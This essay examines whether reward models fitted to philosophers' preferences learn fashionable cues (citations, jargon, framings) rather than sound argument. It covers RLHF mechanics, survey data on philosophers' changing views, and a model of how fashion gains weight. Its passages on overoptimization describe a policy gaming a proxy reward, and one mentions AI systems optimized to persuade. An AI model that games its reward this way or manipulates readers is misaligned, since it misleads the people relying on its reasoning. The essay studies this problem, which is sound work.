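# Reward models that learn philosophical fashion instead of insight

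## Preference training and questions without an answer key

A reward model is a statistical model that takes in a text and outputs a number estimating how much some group of people would prefer that text to other texts. Developers fit it to records of people's choices between pairs of texts, then use its scores to train a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

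The choices usually come from crowdworkers, but a developer who wanted a language model to reason well about philosophy would more likely ask people trained in philosophy. The result would be an expert-preference reward model. It might learn to recognize what those experts judge well, which is soundness, used here more loosely than in logic to mean that a text's reasoning supports its claims. The model might also learn fashion, meaning whatever wins philosophers' approval at a given time without adding support for the conclusion, such as a framing popular this decade or a citation to the right person. A language model trained on the reward model's scores would then get better at sounding like a good philosopher, and it's not obvious who could distinguish that from reasoning well.

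### From a choice to a score

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes RLHF as having two steps. Developers first train a reward model on pairwise preferences pooled from many raters, so that it can score any piece of text. Then they optimize the language model against those scores.

Preference training asks raters to compare answers, rather than give marks out of ten or write model answers, because judging is far easier than writing, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF. People can reliably say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one themselves. His opening example is a pair of short poems about an optimistic goldfish, from two different chatbots. A reader can pick one even though neither poem can be wrong. Some interfaces also ask how strongly the rater prefers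 it (Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale), but nearly everyone trains only on which text the rater preferred.

A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns these wins and losses into scores. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of texts A and B. The probability that a rater prefers A is then the logistic function of the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

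Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and the probability climbs towards 1 as A pulls ahead.

Suppose a philosopher compares two answers to the question of whether one can wrong a dead person by breaking a promise to them. A half-trained reward model gives answer A a reward of 1.2 and answer B a reward of 0.4. From the difference of 0.8, the model predicts that she will prefer A with a probability of about 69%. The training error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to her choice, which is 0.37 if she picks A and 1.17 if she picks B. After each comparison, the training algorithm slightly raises the winner's reward and lowers the loser's, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the other outcome (0.31 if she picks A, 0.69 if she picks B). Over many comparisons, the reward gaps come to match how often philosophers prefer one kind of answer to another.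 If they favour answers like A over answers like B 69 times in 100, the gap settles near 0.8, and if they do so 90 times in 100, it settles near 2.2.

The model's predictions depend only on the differences between rewards. Adding ten to every reward would leave every prediction unchanged, so a reward of 1.2 doesn't mark an answer as good in any absolute sense. The data also record the philosopher's choice but not her reason for it. She may have picked A because it separated two senses of "wronging the dead" that B treated as one, or because she recognised the literature that A draws on and found that reassuring. Either reason would produce the same entry. Lambert lists many things that the single reward number combines, including honesty, tone, length and taste, as well as the rater's psychology and culture and even the interface the rater used.

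The language model in training is called the policy. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Without a limit, this tends to end badly, because the reward model scores every text, even odd ones unlike anything the raters saw. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the model that training started from, usually measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer the policy writes, they divide the probability the policy now gives it by the probability the starting model gave it, and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms. If answer A has become about 7.4 times as likely, the natural logarithm is 2. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the penalty is 0.2, which reduces A's reward from 1.2 to 1.0.

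The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but not in which direction. A move towards tighter arguments receives the same penalty as a move towards a more knowing tone if both shift the probabilities by the same amount.

The proxy reward is the score that training pushes up, and it stands in for the quality researchers want. To check whether quality is rising too, they need a gold reward, a measure they trust more and keep out of training, such as the verdicts of fresh judges with more time. Overoptimization is training past the point where raising the proxy reward still improves quality. It can happen even with a reward model that predicts raters' choices well, because, as Lambert points out, that accuracy is only a proxy for how good the policy turns out.

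Lambert and colleagues trace part of the difficulty to the origins of RLHF's mathematics. Reinforcement learning developed around control problems and games, where a designer could define success precisely, for example as moving a machine with the least energy. Most such reward functions have a definite best behaviour. RLHF applies the same optimization methods to a model of human preferences, which has no definite best behaviour.

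### Where a checker decides

Much of the recent progress in language models comes from training that needs no rater. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with a known one, and in programming, it can run the code against a set of tests. The reward depends only on whether the output passes the check, so a well-written solution with a wrong answer gets no reward.

Checkers also have faults. A set of tests may pass a broken program, and a policy under training may well find the flaw in the tests. But anyone who suspects this can run the program on another input and see it fail, so they don't have to rely only on people's opinions of the code. Even preference data can have this advantage. Lambert notes that in mathematics, developers can build preference pairs automatically by ranking a correct solution above an incorrect one.

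Reasoning models (language models that work through a problem at length before answering) made their fast gains on tasks of this checkable kind, as Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, observe. What interests them is the rest. They call a question conceptual, roughly, if it meets two conditions:

- nobody has realistic access to the true answer, and there is no widely accepted method for settling the question;
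- people can nonetheless make progress on it by considering and debating arguments.

By this definition, a question can be hard and unsolved without being conceptual. Cooper and colleagues count the Riemann hypothesis as non-conceptual because everyone agrees that a proof would settle it. Whether a given chemical causes cancer is also non-conceptual. Many fields contain both kinds of question. In voting theory, a proof can settle whether a set of axioms is mutually inconsistent, but which properties a voting rule ought to have is a conceptual question. The announcement *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, from the same project, also classes forecasts of the far future and many questions about AI safety as conceptual.

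Philosophy is the clearest case of questions without an answer key because little else is mixed in. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his early work on cryptographic currencies, has written about this for years. His *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) describes philosophy as what people do with questions they have no established method for answering, and as in one sense the opposite of mathematics. A proof settles a mathematical dispute, perhaps after a round or two of repairs, but in philosophy there may be no fixed number of rounds of argument and counterargument that is enough, and nobody can be sure that the current answer is final.

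The second condition matters just as much, because without it a reward model would have nothing to get right. Cooper and colleagues imagine Alice, who proposes utilitarianism, and Bob, who objects that it runs into trouble when utilities are infinite. Whether utilitarianism is true remains open. But if Alice had said she was only concerned with finite cases, Bob's objection would be nearly irrelevant, and a utilitarian and a Kantian could agree on that. They add that philosophy textbooks mostly teach arguments, because both sides of a debate often agree that certain arguments are important even though the debate is never settled. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, similarly describes conceptual domains as ones where people contest the conclusions but can still judge individual arguments.

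It is disputed how many philosophical questions have known answers. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog agrees that philosophical answers are generally unverifiable but argues that people still know quite a few of them, such as that the external world is real or that average utilitarianism is mistaken. That may be right, but somebody has to decide which answers to use in training, and a list drawn up by philosophers is one more set of expert judgments. A gold reward for conceptual questions has the same problem, because it will nearly always be other people's opinion of the text, whereas in mathematics it can be the correct answer.

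### The claim

The worry about fashion comes as a chain of three claims.

1. The reward model picks up fashion. Experts' choices depend partly on fashion, or merely go along with it, and the fitted scores carry this over.
2. Optimization amplifies it. The policy shifts towards whatever raises the score, and where a fashionable touch is easier to add than a better argument, the texts end up more fashionable than anything the experts compared, and no sounder.
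3. Nobody notices. The people who would check the trained policy belong to the same community as the raters, and the texts look good to them as well.

All three have to hold. A small bonus for famous citations does little damage if optimization leaves it small. If philosophers could see the problem, they would complain that the model had become mannered, and the developer would collect new comparisons and treat the episode as an ordinary training bug. The shared blind spot makes the claim both alarming and awkward to test. None of this assumes that the experts are bad judges.

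*AI for AI for epistemics* (2026), an essay on using AI to build better tools for reasoning, describes a more general version of the same risk. It cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people optimize for it, and warns that we could end up with a system highly optimized for the wrong thing and not know how to detect it. Its example of the harm is a civilization that hands the universe over to digital minds that aren't conscious, or one that mistreats digital minds that deserve moral concern.

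### Philosophical competence that lags

Most people who worry about this are concerned about these stakes rather than the quality of philosophy journals. Some hope that AI systems will help settle questions in ethics or in decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. Others want help with alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Part of that work is what Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, calls conceptual research. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available* presents a dataset meant to help AI assistants become useful for such research earlier, relative to their general abilities, than they otherwise would.

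Wei Dai worries that AI's philosophical ability will lag behind its other abilities. *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024) compares the problem to the image generators of the time, which produced attractive landscapes but drew hands with six fingers. Hands were rare and poorly visible in the training images. Good philosophy is likewise scarce in the training text, and a lot of unhelpful material is labeled philosophy. Hand generation could be fixed because developers could photograph more hands, people understand how a hand works, and anybody can spot a sixth finger. He finds no counterpart to these advantages in philosophy. He later added in a comment that hand generation had improved a lot, which is consistent with his argument, but one analogy can't establish that philosophy will stay behind.

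He has kept returning to the point. *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) asks why almost nobody else works on metaphilosophy, and reports that one acquaintance expected philosophical competence to be fairly easy to ensure but was too busy to publish the idea. In *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), he lists AI philosophical competence as necessary both for AI-assisted safety research and for avoiding catastrophic philosophical mistakes once very capable AI arrives. In a 2026 interview, Forethought asked him whether the wisdom of frontier systems will inevitably lag dangerously behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science.

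An expert-preference reward model looks like the natural remedy, and Bentham's Bulldog proposes something close to it. Philosophers would grade AI systems on how well they reason, not on whether they reach the grader's favourite conclusion. Developers would use the grades to improve the systems until they surpassed most philosophers, and those systems would then grade their successors, and so on. The plan relies on people recognising good philosophy better than they can write it, which is Lambert's reason for collecting comparisons. That seems true of most readers of Derek Parfit. But even if people are better on average at recognising good philosophy than at writing it, their judgements may still favour fashionable work. The first AI graders would then learn that bias, and nothing in the plan as described would remove it.

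In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Wei Dai doubts this kind of plan. He splits philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas, evaluating them, and updating some hidden state of mind that changes how one does both. He sees the appeal of training a model of the evaluating part and searching for the arguments it rates highest, and he allows that this might work out well. But he objects that it leaves out the other two parts, and without a better understanding of what philosophy is, he sees no way to be confident that the result won't be disastrous in the long run. A reward model trained on one year's comparisons closely fits his description, because it keeps that year's standards while the philosophers who made the comparisons go on to change their minds.

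A commenter on the essay about hands objected that RLHF rewards whatever looks good to the rater in economic policy as much as in ethics, so researchers would do better to work on the general problem. The commenter also argued that people would notice if their AI systems were philosophically incompetent and wouldn't trust them with important decisions, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. Wei Dai answered that a bad economic policy can probably be reversed, and that AI systems optimized for persuasion might leave people defenceless against bad philosophical arguments.

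The comparison with mathematicians seems to me the weakest part of the objection, since mathematicians have proofs to check.

The rest of the argument is persuasive. If the mechanism is the same wherever people rate texts, then experiments on crowdworkers, doctors or programmers are also indirect evidence about philosophers. Only indirect evidence exists for now, because nobody appears to have trained a language model on philosophers' ratings and then directly measured the effect of fashion.

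## What distinguishes fashion from insight in philosophy

Suppose two answers to the question about promises to the dead give the same argument, but one also cites Derek Parfit, and philosophers prefer that one. One way to test whether this preference is fashion is to ask whether competent philosophers from another period, or from another school today, would still approve of the citation if it added no support for the conclusion. If they wouldn't, the approval depended on the readers' period or school, and the citation is fashion. An insight is a sound contribution that changes what a careful reader has reason to believe about the question, and it should do the same for careful readers in other periods and schools.

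The comparison with imagined readers only works if they know every definition and fact the argument relies on, and lack only the knowledge of what people currently admire. A philosopher from 1900 couldn't follow an argument in modern logic until somebody explained the notation, so her indifference to it before then would prove nothing about its merit.

The result can still mislead. Readers in every period may prefer long or confident answers, in which case changing the period won't expose the bias. Conversely, only one community may approve of something that really does help. For example, the mistake of inferring "someone is everyone's mother" from "everyone has a mother" is easy to miss in a less obvious form. A school that had never learned to notice it wouldn't reward an answer for avoiding it, even though avoiding it makes the answer sounder. The test holds the support fixed because approval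 that a feature earns by adding support isn't fashion, however local the approval is.

Somebody therefore has to judge whether a feature adds support. That judgment concerns only a single step in a single argument, and people who disagree about the conclusion can often agree on it, as with Bob's objection about infinite utilities. This makes the test less circular than it looks.

### Terms, citations, hedges and framings

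A "mere Cambridge change", Peter Geach's term, is a change in what is true of something without any change in the thing itself. For example, a man becomes an uncle when his sister gives birth, even if nothing in him changes. Someone might argue that breaking a promise to a dead woman changes her only in this way, that no such change can harm anyone, and that the promise-breaker therefore doesn't harm her. If the argument needs the distinction several more times, the term saves a sentence or two at each step and makes it easier to check that the author means the same thing throughout. It would also help a reader from another school once she had learned the definition. If an answer mentions Cambridge changes in its first line and never needs the distinction again, the term only indicates where the author probably studied.

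*Rule 19 for history of philosophy* advises avoiding jargon and formalism unless the gain in clarity or rigour is worth the burden on the reader. A rater can check this by replacing a term with plain words and seeing what the argument loses. A list of suspicious words couldn't replace this check. Brian Weatherson of the University of Michigan points out in *2.90 Norms*, a chapter of his *A History of Philosophy Journals, Volume 1* (2022), that philosophers can mark their writing as up to date by discussing the "commitments" of an "account" where they might have discussed the consequences of a theory. But commitments are also a real subject, and anyone writing about them has to use the word.

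Citations vary in the same way. An answer about elections might claim that no method of ranking candidates satisfies a certain set of conditions, and cite Kenneth Arrow's proof. Without the citation, most readers would have no reason to accept the claim. Another answer might begin by remarking that nobody since Parfit can think about persons in the old way. Removing that remark would not affect the rest of the answer.

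A citation is harder to classify when it works as testimony, offered because a careful philosopher spent years on the question and came to this view. That is some evidence, but in philosophy usually not much, because equally careful people have come to the opposite view. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers Survey of 1,785 philosophers, 51.9% accepted or leaned towards physicalism, the view that the mind is physical, and 32.1% accepted or leaned towards its denial. An author can find a famous name for either side. If readers would think less of the same argument under an unknown name, most of the difference is probably due to fashion.

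Hedges complicate the test because they change the conclusion. "Perhaps we can wrong the dead" is always easier to defend than "we can wrong the dead". It's better to compare the strength of the claim with the strength of the argument. If the argument makes the conclusion about 90% likely, an author who writes only that it "may" be true has withheld information from the reader. Doing this to avoid criticism is strategic hedging. A hedge that matches the evidence also tends to be specific. "This holds only if a person's interests can outlast her life" gives critics a condition they can dispute, whereas "arguably" and "in some sense" don't. Philosophers who admire boldness and those who admire caution would disagree about "arguably", but both could use the condition about interests.

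Some framings are popular because they solved a problem. In the first half of the twentieth century, logicians had several rival systems for reasoning about necessity and possibility, but no good account of what the differences between them meant. Around 1960, Saul Kripke and others showed that the main systems correspond to different assumptions about which possible worlds (ways things could have been) are possible relative to which others. Talk of possible worlds deservedly spread through philosophy. But a later author who restates a simple point about promises as a claim about "nearby worlds" may only make it sound more rigorous. The framing's past success doesn't show that it helps in this text, but a rater with limited time may well assume that it does. Framings are also the hardest of these features to remove for a comparison, because a framing partly determines which objections seem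 relevant.

### How much philosophers' views and topics change

Bourget and Chalmers had first run their survey in 2009, with 931 philosophers from 99 departments, so they could measure how much opinion changed over eleven years. They limited the comparison to similar departments, where 648 people (27% of those invited) completed the 2020 survey. For each view, they took the percentage of respondents who endorsed it and subtracted the average percentage across all the answers to that question. If half the respondents accept one of two answers and 30% accept the other, the average is 40% and the more popular answer scores 10. The swing is the change in this score between the two surveys.

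The largest swing was 7.5 points away from invariantism, the view that the standard for knowing something doesn't vary with the context of conversation. Support for non-classical logics, which drop some rule of standard logic, rose by 6.7 points. The leading answer changed on two questions, including one on aesthetic value, which more respondents thought subjective than objective in 2020, the reverse of 2009. These shifts are modest, and the philosophers who answered both surveys mostly moved by less than two points. Part of the overall change seems to come from younger philosophers joining departments. Departments moved towards accepting a priori knowledge (knowledge that doesn't rest on experience), while the people who answered twice moved away from it.

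Bourget and Chalmers also asked which dead philosophers people identified with. Descartes, Lewis, Leibniz and Marx gained the most between the surveys, and Davidson, Wittgenstein, Locke and Hegel lost the most. Philosophers might have liked an answer in Wittgenstein's style slightly more in 2009 than at the time of the later survey.

Over a century, topics have changed far more than this. Weatherson analysed 32,261 articles, published in twelve leading journals between 1876 and 2013, using a topic model, a program that counts the words in each article to find groups of words that tend to occur together. He set it to find 90 groups and labelled each one. The group in *2.3 Life and Value* made up 9.6% of articles in 1913 and 0.4% in 2007. Idealism, roughly the view that reality is fundamentally mental, dominated the journals before the First World War and has since almost vanished from them.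 *A big-data contribution to the history of philosophy* (2020), a blog post about Weatherson's project, dates the steep decline to after 1925. In the 2020 survey, only 6.6% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards idealism about the external world.

Recognition can also come late. Bertrand Russell's "On Denoting", now among the most famous papers of its century, appeared in the journal *Mind* in 1905 between two articles on idealism, and Weatherson finds almost no sign of Russell's influence in the journals of the time. A conscientious, well-read person comparing papers in 1905 could still have preferred the idealists to Russell. The idea of wide content, that what a person's thoughts are about depends partly on her surroundings, goes back to work by Kripke and Hilary Putnam in the early 1970s. According to *4.8 Philosophy of Mind*, the topic didn't peak until 1992, at 2.4% of articles.

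Word counts can't separate a new subject from a new style, however. In *1.9 Strengths and Weaknesses*, Weatherson imagines philosophers replacing the words "objections", "theories" and "consequences" with "worries", "accounts" and "commitments". His program would treat the new vocabulary as a new topic. Something similar seems to have happened with ordinary language philosophy, a mid-20th-century British movement that approached philosophical problems through everyday speech. *2.24 Ordinary Language* describes this as the biggest topic in the model and one of the hardest to classify. Even at its lowest point, in 1893, decades before the movement began, the topic accounts for 3.3% of articles, so the program was presumably grouping articles partly by their plain vocabulary. And when Weatherson pushed the model too hard, the topic of norms began to follow current buzzwords instead of any subject.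 A reward model can learn from more than word counts, so the parallel is loose, but it too has to work out from texts which features come from the content and which from the style.

### Why change alone doesn't show fashion

Philosophers would also drop topics and change their opinions if they were making progress. The logical positivists held that a statement is meaningful only if it is true by definition or could be confirmed by experience. Critics pointed out that this principle seems to meet neither condition, and the positivists' attempts to repair it met repeated counterexamples. Most philosophers eventually gave it up. Bentham's Bulldog lists the falsity of logical positivism among the things philosophers now plausibly know. It would be strange to call the shift a change of taste, because the critics' point should trouble anyone who understands the principle, in any period.

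The cause of idealism's fall is less clear. Perhaps realists won because they had the better arguments, but idealists also retired and younger philosophers had other interests. Counting articles can't show how much each factor contributed. A long consensus doesn't show insight either. If today's realists are right, the idealist consensus was wrong for decades.

Sometimes either fashion or insight could explain a change in opinion. Between surveys in 2009 and 2020, philosophers in the comparable departments moved 3.1 points towards the view that a bystander should not divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. Those who answered both surveys moved 5.9 points, their largest swing on any question. Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose earlier work had helped make the case famous, argued in 2008 that the bystander may not divert the trolley after all. Either her argument or her reputation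 may have persuaded people. Finding out would require asking those who changed their minds and testing the argument on readers who didn't know it was hers.

### The objection from expert judgment

A critic could accept all this and still deny that a reward model can go wrong by learning what philosophers currently approve of. The critic's argument has five steps:

1. To call an expert's approval mistaken, one needs a standard that her approval could fail to meet.
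2. On conceptual questions, philosophers have no answer key and no agreed method that would provide one.
3. The only standard left is the considered judgment of competent people.
4. What competent people judge to be good depends on their period and training, and perhaps on human psychology in general.
5. So a reward model that accurately predicts the judgments of today's competent philosophers has learned what good philosophy is, as far as there is anything to learn. "Fashion" is only what later philosophers call standards they no longer share.

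The idea that competent judgment is the standard has a famous precedent in Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), which makes the joint verdict of true judges the standard of beauty. True judges have good sense and delicate perception, and they have practised, compared many works and freed themselves of prejudice. Hume uses this standard to resolve a conflict. He starts from the proverb that there is no disputing about taste, on the grounds that a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself and so can't be incorrect. But he also thinks that ranking the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton is as absurd as thinking a molehill as high as a mountain.

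Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* to explain delicate perception. Two men taste wine from a barrel. One detects a hint of leather, the other a hint of iron, and everybody laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume adds that their taste would have been just as fine if nobody had emptied the barrel, but the others would have been harder to convince. Philosophers have no similar way to check who is right on most of their questions.

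Hume didn't apply his theory of taste to philosophy. He held that opinions, unlike feelings, refer to something outside themselves, so only one of a thousand different opinions on a subject is true. A critic who extends the theory to philosophy therefore has to drop Hume's view that philosophical opinions can be plainly false. Hume did think that true theories are harder to identify in practice than good poems. Philosophical systems had triumphed in one age and collapsed in the next, while Virgil kept his readers, and Hume knew of nothing more exposed to "chance and fashion" than these systems.

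Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* offers more recent support for the claim that philosophical standards are contingent. He uses "human-like" for the kind of philosophy humans would endorse on reflection, and leaves open whether it is also correct in some absolute sense. He thinks there may be no objectively right way to extend a concept to unfamiliar cases. For example, people could extend their existing moral practices in several ways to decide whether medical experiments on pigs are acceptable, and they might care about doing it in their own way without thinking that every rational being would agree. Teaching philosophy to an AI system might then be closer to bringing it up in a culture than to teaching it mathematics. Different humans might also reflect differently, and he compares the question of whose philosophy an AI system should do to the question of whose intentions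 it should follow.

### What philosophers can disown on reflection

The critic starts by appealing to considered judgment but ends up relying on what philosophers choose when a developer shows them two texts. These aren't the same, because people can reject on reflection what first impressed them.

Hume and Carlsmith, whom the critic cites, both allow for a distinction between fashion and insight. Hume warns that a first reading confuses the judgment, and describes a florid, superficial beauty that pleases at first but soon loses its appeal. He also says that authority or prejudice can make a bad poet popular for a time, until posterity or foreigners examine the work. Their examination is nearly the same test as trying a feature on readers from another period or school. Carlsmith asks what humans would endorse on reflection, and distinguishes learning where philosophers have reached a consensus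 from learning whether the consensus is right.

Suppose a philosopher compares 100 pairs of answers. The two answers in each pair give the same argument in different words, but only one cites Parfit, and she picks that one 60 times. A reward model fitted to her choices would give the citation a bonus of about 0.4. When someone points out the pattern, she looks again, finds that the citations added no support to the arguments, and says that they shouldn't have counted. By her own standards, the bonus should be zero. In general, a feature is fashion for a community if its members approve of it but would stop if they learned that it had influenced their judgment without supporting the argument. This definition doesn't assume that there is a true theory of promises, or that philosophers everywhere would eventually agree on one, so an anti-realist about ethics can use it as easily as a realist.

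Bentham's Bulldog suggests that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian could be equally good philosophers and never agree. The definition would still hold in that case, since both could reject the same ornamental citation. Carlsmith also suggests in a note that much of philosophy may be an extension of clear reasoning in general, logical consistency, attention to empirical facts, and heuristics such as parsimony that have worked in fields with more objective answers. If so, many of philosophers' standards are less contingent than the critic's argument requires.

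Some preferences may survive reflection without being either insights or errors. Hume thinks a reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being at fault at any age. A philosopher's preference for brevity or thoroughness could be similar. A reward model that learned that preference would have learned something about the philosopher, but she would have no reason to disown the preference.

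The reply is weakest for framings. Nearly any philosopher would disown a preference for an empty "arguably". But people reflect using standards they learned from others, often the same teachers who taught them what to admire. After careful thought, an Oxford philosopher of 1955 might have concluded that technical vocabulary obscures the problems, while one trained in formal semantics might conclude that plain prose does. If a whole community would stand by its framing on reflection, the framing isn't fashion under the definition. A realist can still say that the community is mistaken, an anti-realist may reply that there is nothing for it to be mistaken about, and the appeal to reflection doesn't settle the dispute.

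### If the critic is right

If good philosophy is simply whatever competent philosophers currently approve of, then a trained policy whose answers please all of them has not failed, and the worry about an unnoticed failure mostly disappears. The reward model could still misjudge what philosophers approve of, but they would dislike the resulting answers as soon as they read them, and the developer could fix the problem like any other training bug.

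The developer would also have to decide which philosophers to include. In the 2020 survey, the share of specialists in metaphysics and epistemology was 1.54 times as large among respondents as in the profession surveyed, while the share of historians of philosophy was only 0.73 times as large. A developer who relies on volunteers could easily get a similar imbalance, and the scores would then misrepresent even what philosophers currently approve of.

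By 2040, a reward model fitted in 2026 may be wrong by the only standard the critic accepts, which is philosophers' current approval. The developer can collect new comparisons, but by then philosophers may have learned much of their philosophy from AI systems trained on the old scores, and their approval may have changed less than it otherwise would have. The critic can't call this a loss, because the philosophers of 2040 would approve of the result. Anyone who thinks it would be a loss already accepts some standard beyond current approval.

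## How a reward model comes to score fashion

Because the philosopher chose the answer citing Parfit 60 times out of 100, the reward model learned a bonus of about 0.4 for the citation. The bonus came from her choices, so any reward model that fitted them well would have learned it. But a reward model can score a text higher for its citations even if no expert ever preferred a text for having them. The reason may be that citations and good arguments tend to occur in the same texts, or that the language model from which the developer built the reward model was already biased towards citations. Asking the experts to judge more carefully helps only if the bias came from their judgments.

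### Experts who reward the cue

An expert may reward a famous name because she enjoys recognising it or, more sensibly, because she takes it as evidence of quality. Checking every step of a long answer can take half an hour, and if she has only ten minutes, knowing that the author has read Parfit gives her some evidence about the steps she skipped. She would probably defend only the second reason, at least as a shortcut, but the reward model learns the same bonus for famous names in either case.

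Pooling ratings from experts in several schools removes some of the bonus for fashionable answers. If one school likes answers in Wittgenstein's style and another likes answers in David Lewis's, each style gets a smaller bonus from the pooled ratings than from the school that likes it. Pooling doesn't reduce a preference that all the schools share.

### When experts reward only soundness

Fashion can get into the reward model's scores even if the experts see exactly how sound each answer is and judge by nothing else.

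Graduate school teaches people how to build arguments, whom to cite, and which terms are current. So among answers by writers of mixed ability, the fashionable ones will tend to be sounder. Let s be an answer's soundness and f its fashion, each scaled to mean zero and variance one, and let ρ be their correlation.

A reward model can detect fashion almost perfectly, because signs of it such as citations are visible in the text. Soundness is harder to detect, because the model has to follow the argument and find where it fails. Suppose the model observes s + e, where the error e has mean zero and variance τ² and is independent of s and f.

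For simplicity, let the experts give each answer a mark equal to s, and let the developer fit a score of the form a(s + e) + bf to these marks. In the best fit, the remaining error can't correlate with either input, because the model could use any such correlation to predict the marks better. This gives one equation for each input:

a(1 + τ²) + bρ = 1

aρ + b = ρ

From the second equation, b = ρ(1 − a). Substituting this into the first gives the two weights:

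a = (1 − ρ²) / (1 + τ² − ρ²)

b = ρτ² / (1 + τ² − ρ²)

With a correlation of 0.5 between soundness and fashion, the weights are as follows:

| Error variance τ² | Weight on perceived soundness | Weight on fashion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

No expert rewarded fashion, but in the last row it counts for twice as much as soundness. Making an answer one standard deviation more fashionable raises its score by 0.4 on average, compared with 0.2 for making it one standard deviation sounder.

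The model in that row can follow arguments somewhat. The soundness it perceives has a correlation of 0.5 with real soundness, which makes it as good a guide as fashion. In general, fashion gets the larger weight once τ² exceeds (1 − ρ²)/ρ. That threshold is 1.5 if ρ is 0.5, and 4.8 if ρ is 0.2. Nobody seems to have measured τ² or ρ for philosophy.

Real reward models usually learn from choices instead of marks, and they aren't linear. If soundness, fashion and the errors all follow bell curves, fitting to choices rescales the two weights without changing their ratio. Nonlinearity makes the exact numbers unreliable, but the tendency to score fashion should remain as long as the model detects fashion much more reliably than soundness.

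### Why more of the same labels don't help

More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't change the weights in the table, because a model would reach those same weights with unlimited data. More labels average out experts' mistakes, but these experts make none. The error is in how the reward model reads the texts, and more data doesn't reduce it. A model fitted to a small sample might by chance put less weight on fashion than the table shows, and more data would then increase that weight.

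Testing the reward model on fresh comparisons from the same source won't expose the problem either. With the values in the last row and the same bell curves, a reward model that uses fashion identifies the sounder of two answers about 72% of the time. A model that ignores fashion and relies only on its estimate of how sound the arguments are is right about 67% of the time. A developer who picks the more accurate model therefore picks the one that rewards fashion. That would be the right choice for ranking essays by human philosophers, but not once a policy learns to add the citations without the skill that usually comes with them.

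A reward model relies less on fashion when it perceives soundness more accurately. Cutting the error variance from 3 to 0.25 lowers the weight on fashion from 0.40 to 0.13 and raises the weight on perceived soundness from 0.20 to 0.75. A developer could try to reduce the error by using a larger base model or by letting the reward model reason through an argument before scoring it. Experts could also mark the step where an argument fails, instead of only picking the better argument.

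Another remedy is to collect labels on answers written for the purpose. Philosophers could write fashionable answers with bad arguments and plain answers with good ones until fashion and soundness were uncorrelated in the data. The weight on fashion would then be zero, however poor the model's perception of soundness. This would make the scores fair to plain writers, but with an error variance of 3, the weight on perceived soundness would rise only to 0.25, so the scores would still not be very informative.

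None of this removes a bias in the experts' own judgments. If they add φ times f to every mark, the best weight on fashion becomes b + φ, and even a model with perfect perception still puts a weight of φ on fashion. A developer can estimate φ by showing experts pairs of answers that make the same argument, like the Parfit pairs. If the experts choose each answer half the time and the reward model still scores the one with the citation higher, something other than the experts' bias caused the bonus.

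### What the base model brings

Developers make a reward model by adjusting a base model, a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text, until its scores fit the comparisons. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined how far the base model's leanings survive this adjustment.

The researchers tested ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and some on Meta's Llama. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or part of one) as an answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. Earlier work had compared two models that the same developer had trained on the same comparisons but built on different base models. One gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the other to variants of "Freedom". Across 54 versions of the question, the Llama-based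 models ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, around 0.4 standard deviations. The base models showed the same pattern in the probabilities they gave these words before any preference training.

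Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings for both. In training on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third, and then held steady. They estimate that mitigating the gap takes around 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both others after 100,000. A striking gap also remained between Llama and Gemma models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, but that team used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write, which may have preserved its leanings as well.

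The experiments show that two reward models can learn from the same people and still differ systematically in what they favour, though the evidence concerns love and freedom in one-word answers, which is far from philosophical fashion in essays. Applying the result to philosophy is therefore a guess. A base model was probably trained on thousands of texts that describe some philosophers as seminal or rigorous and hardly mention others. If this makes it favour the first group, experts' comparisons may correct the leaning only where they bear on it. When both answers in nearly every pair cite the same few authors, the training algorithm is unlikely to change how the model treats those authors or the ones nobody cites.

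The number of comparisons is also a practical problem. If each comparison takes ten minutes, 100,000 would take one philosopher more than eight years of full-time work.

### A dataset of rated arguments

The dataset that Cooper and colleagues built is probably the closest thing to training data for an expert-preference reward model in philosophy. The paper describes a set of position texts, 951 critiques that try to refute them, and 1,458 expert ratings of the critiques. The topics include decision theory, ethics, the philosophy of mind and AI safety.

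Raters give each critique seven numbers between zero and one. Centrality is how much the position depends on the claims the critique attacks, strength is how far the critique refutes those claims, and correctness is the share of the critique that is true. The other four measure clarity, dead weight (content that adds nothing to the argument), focus on a single issue, and overall quality.

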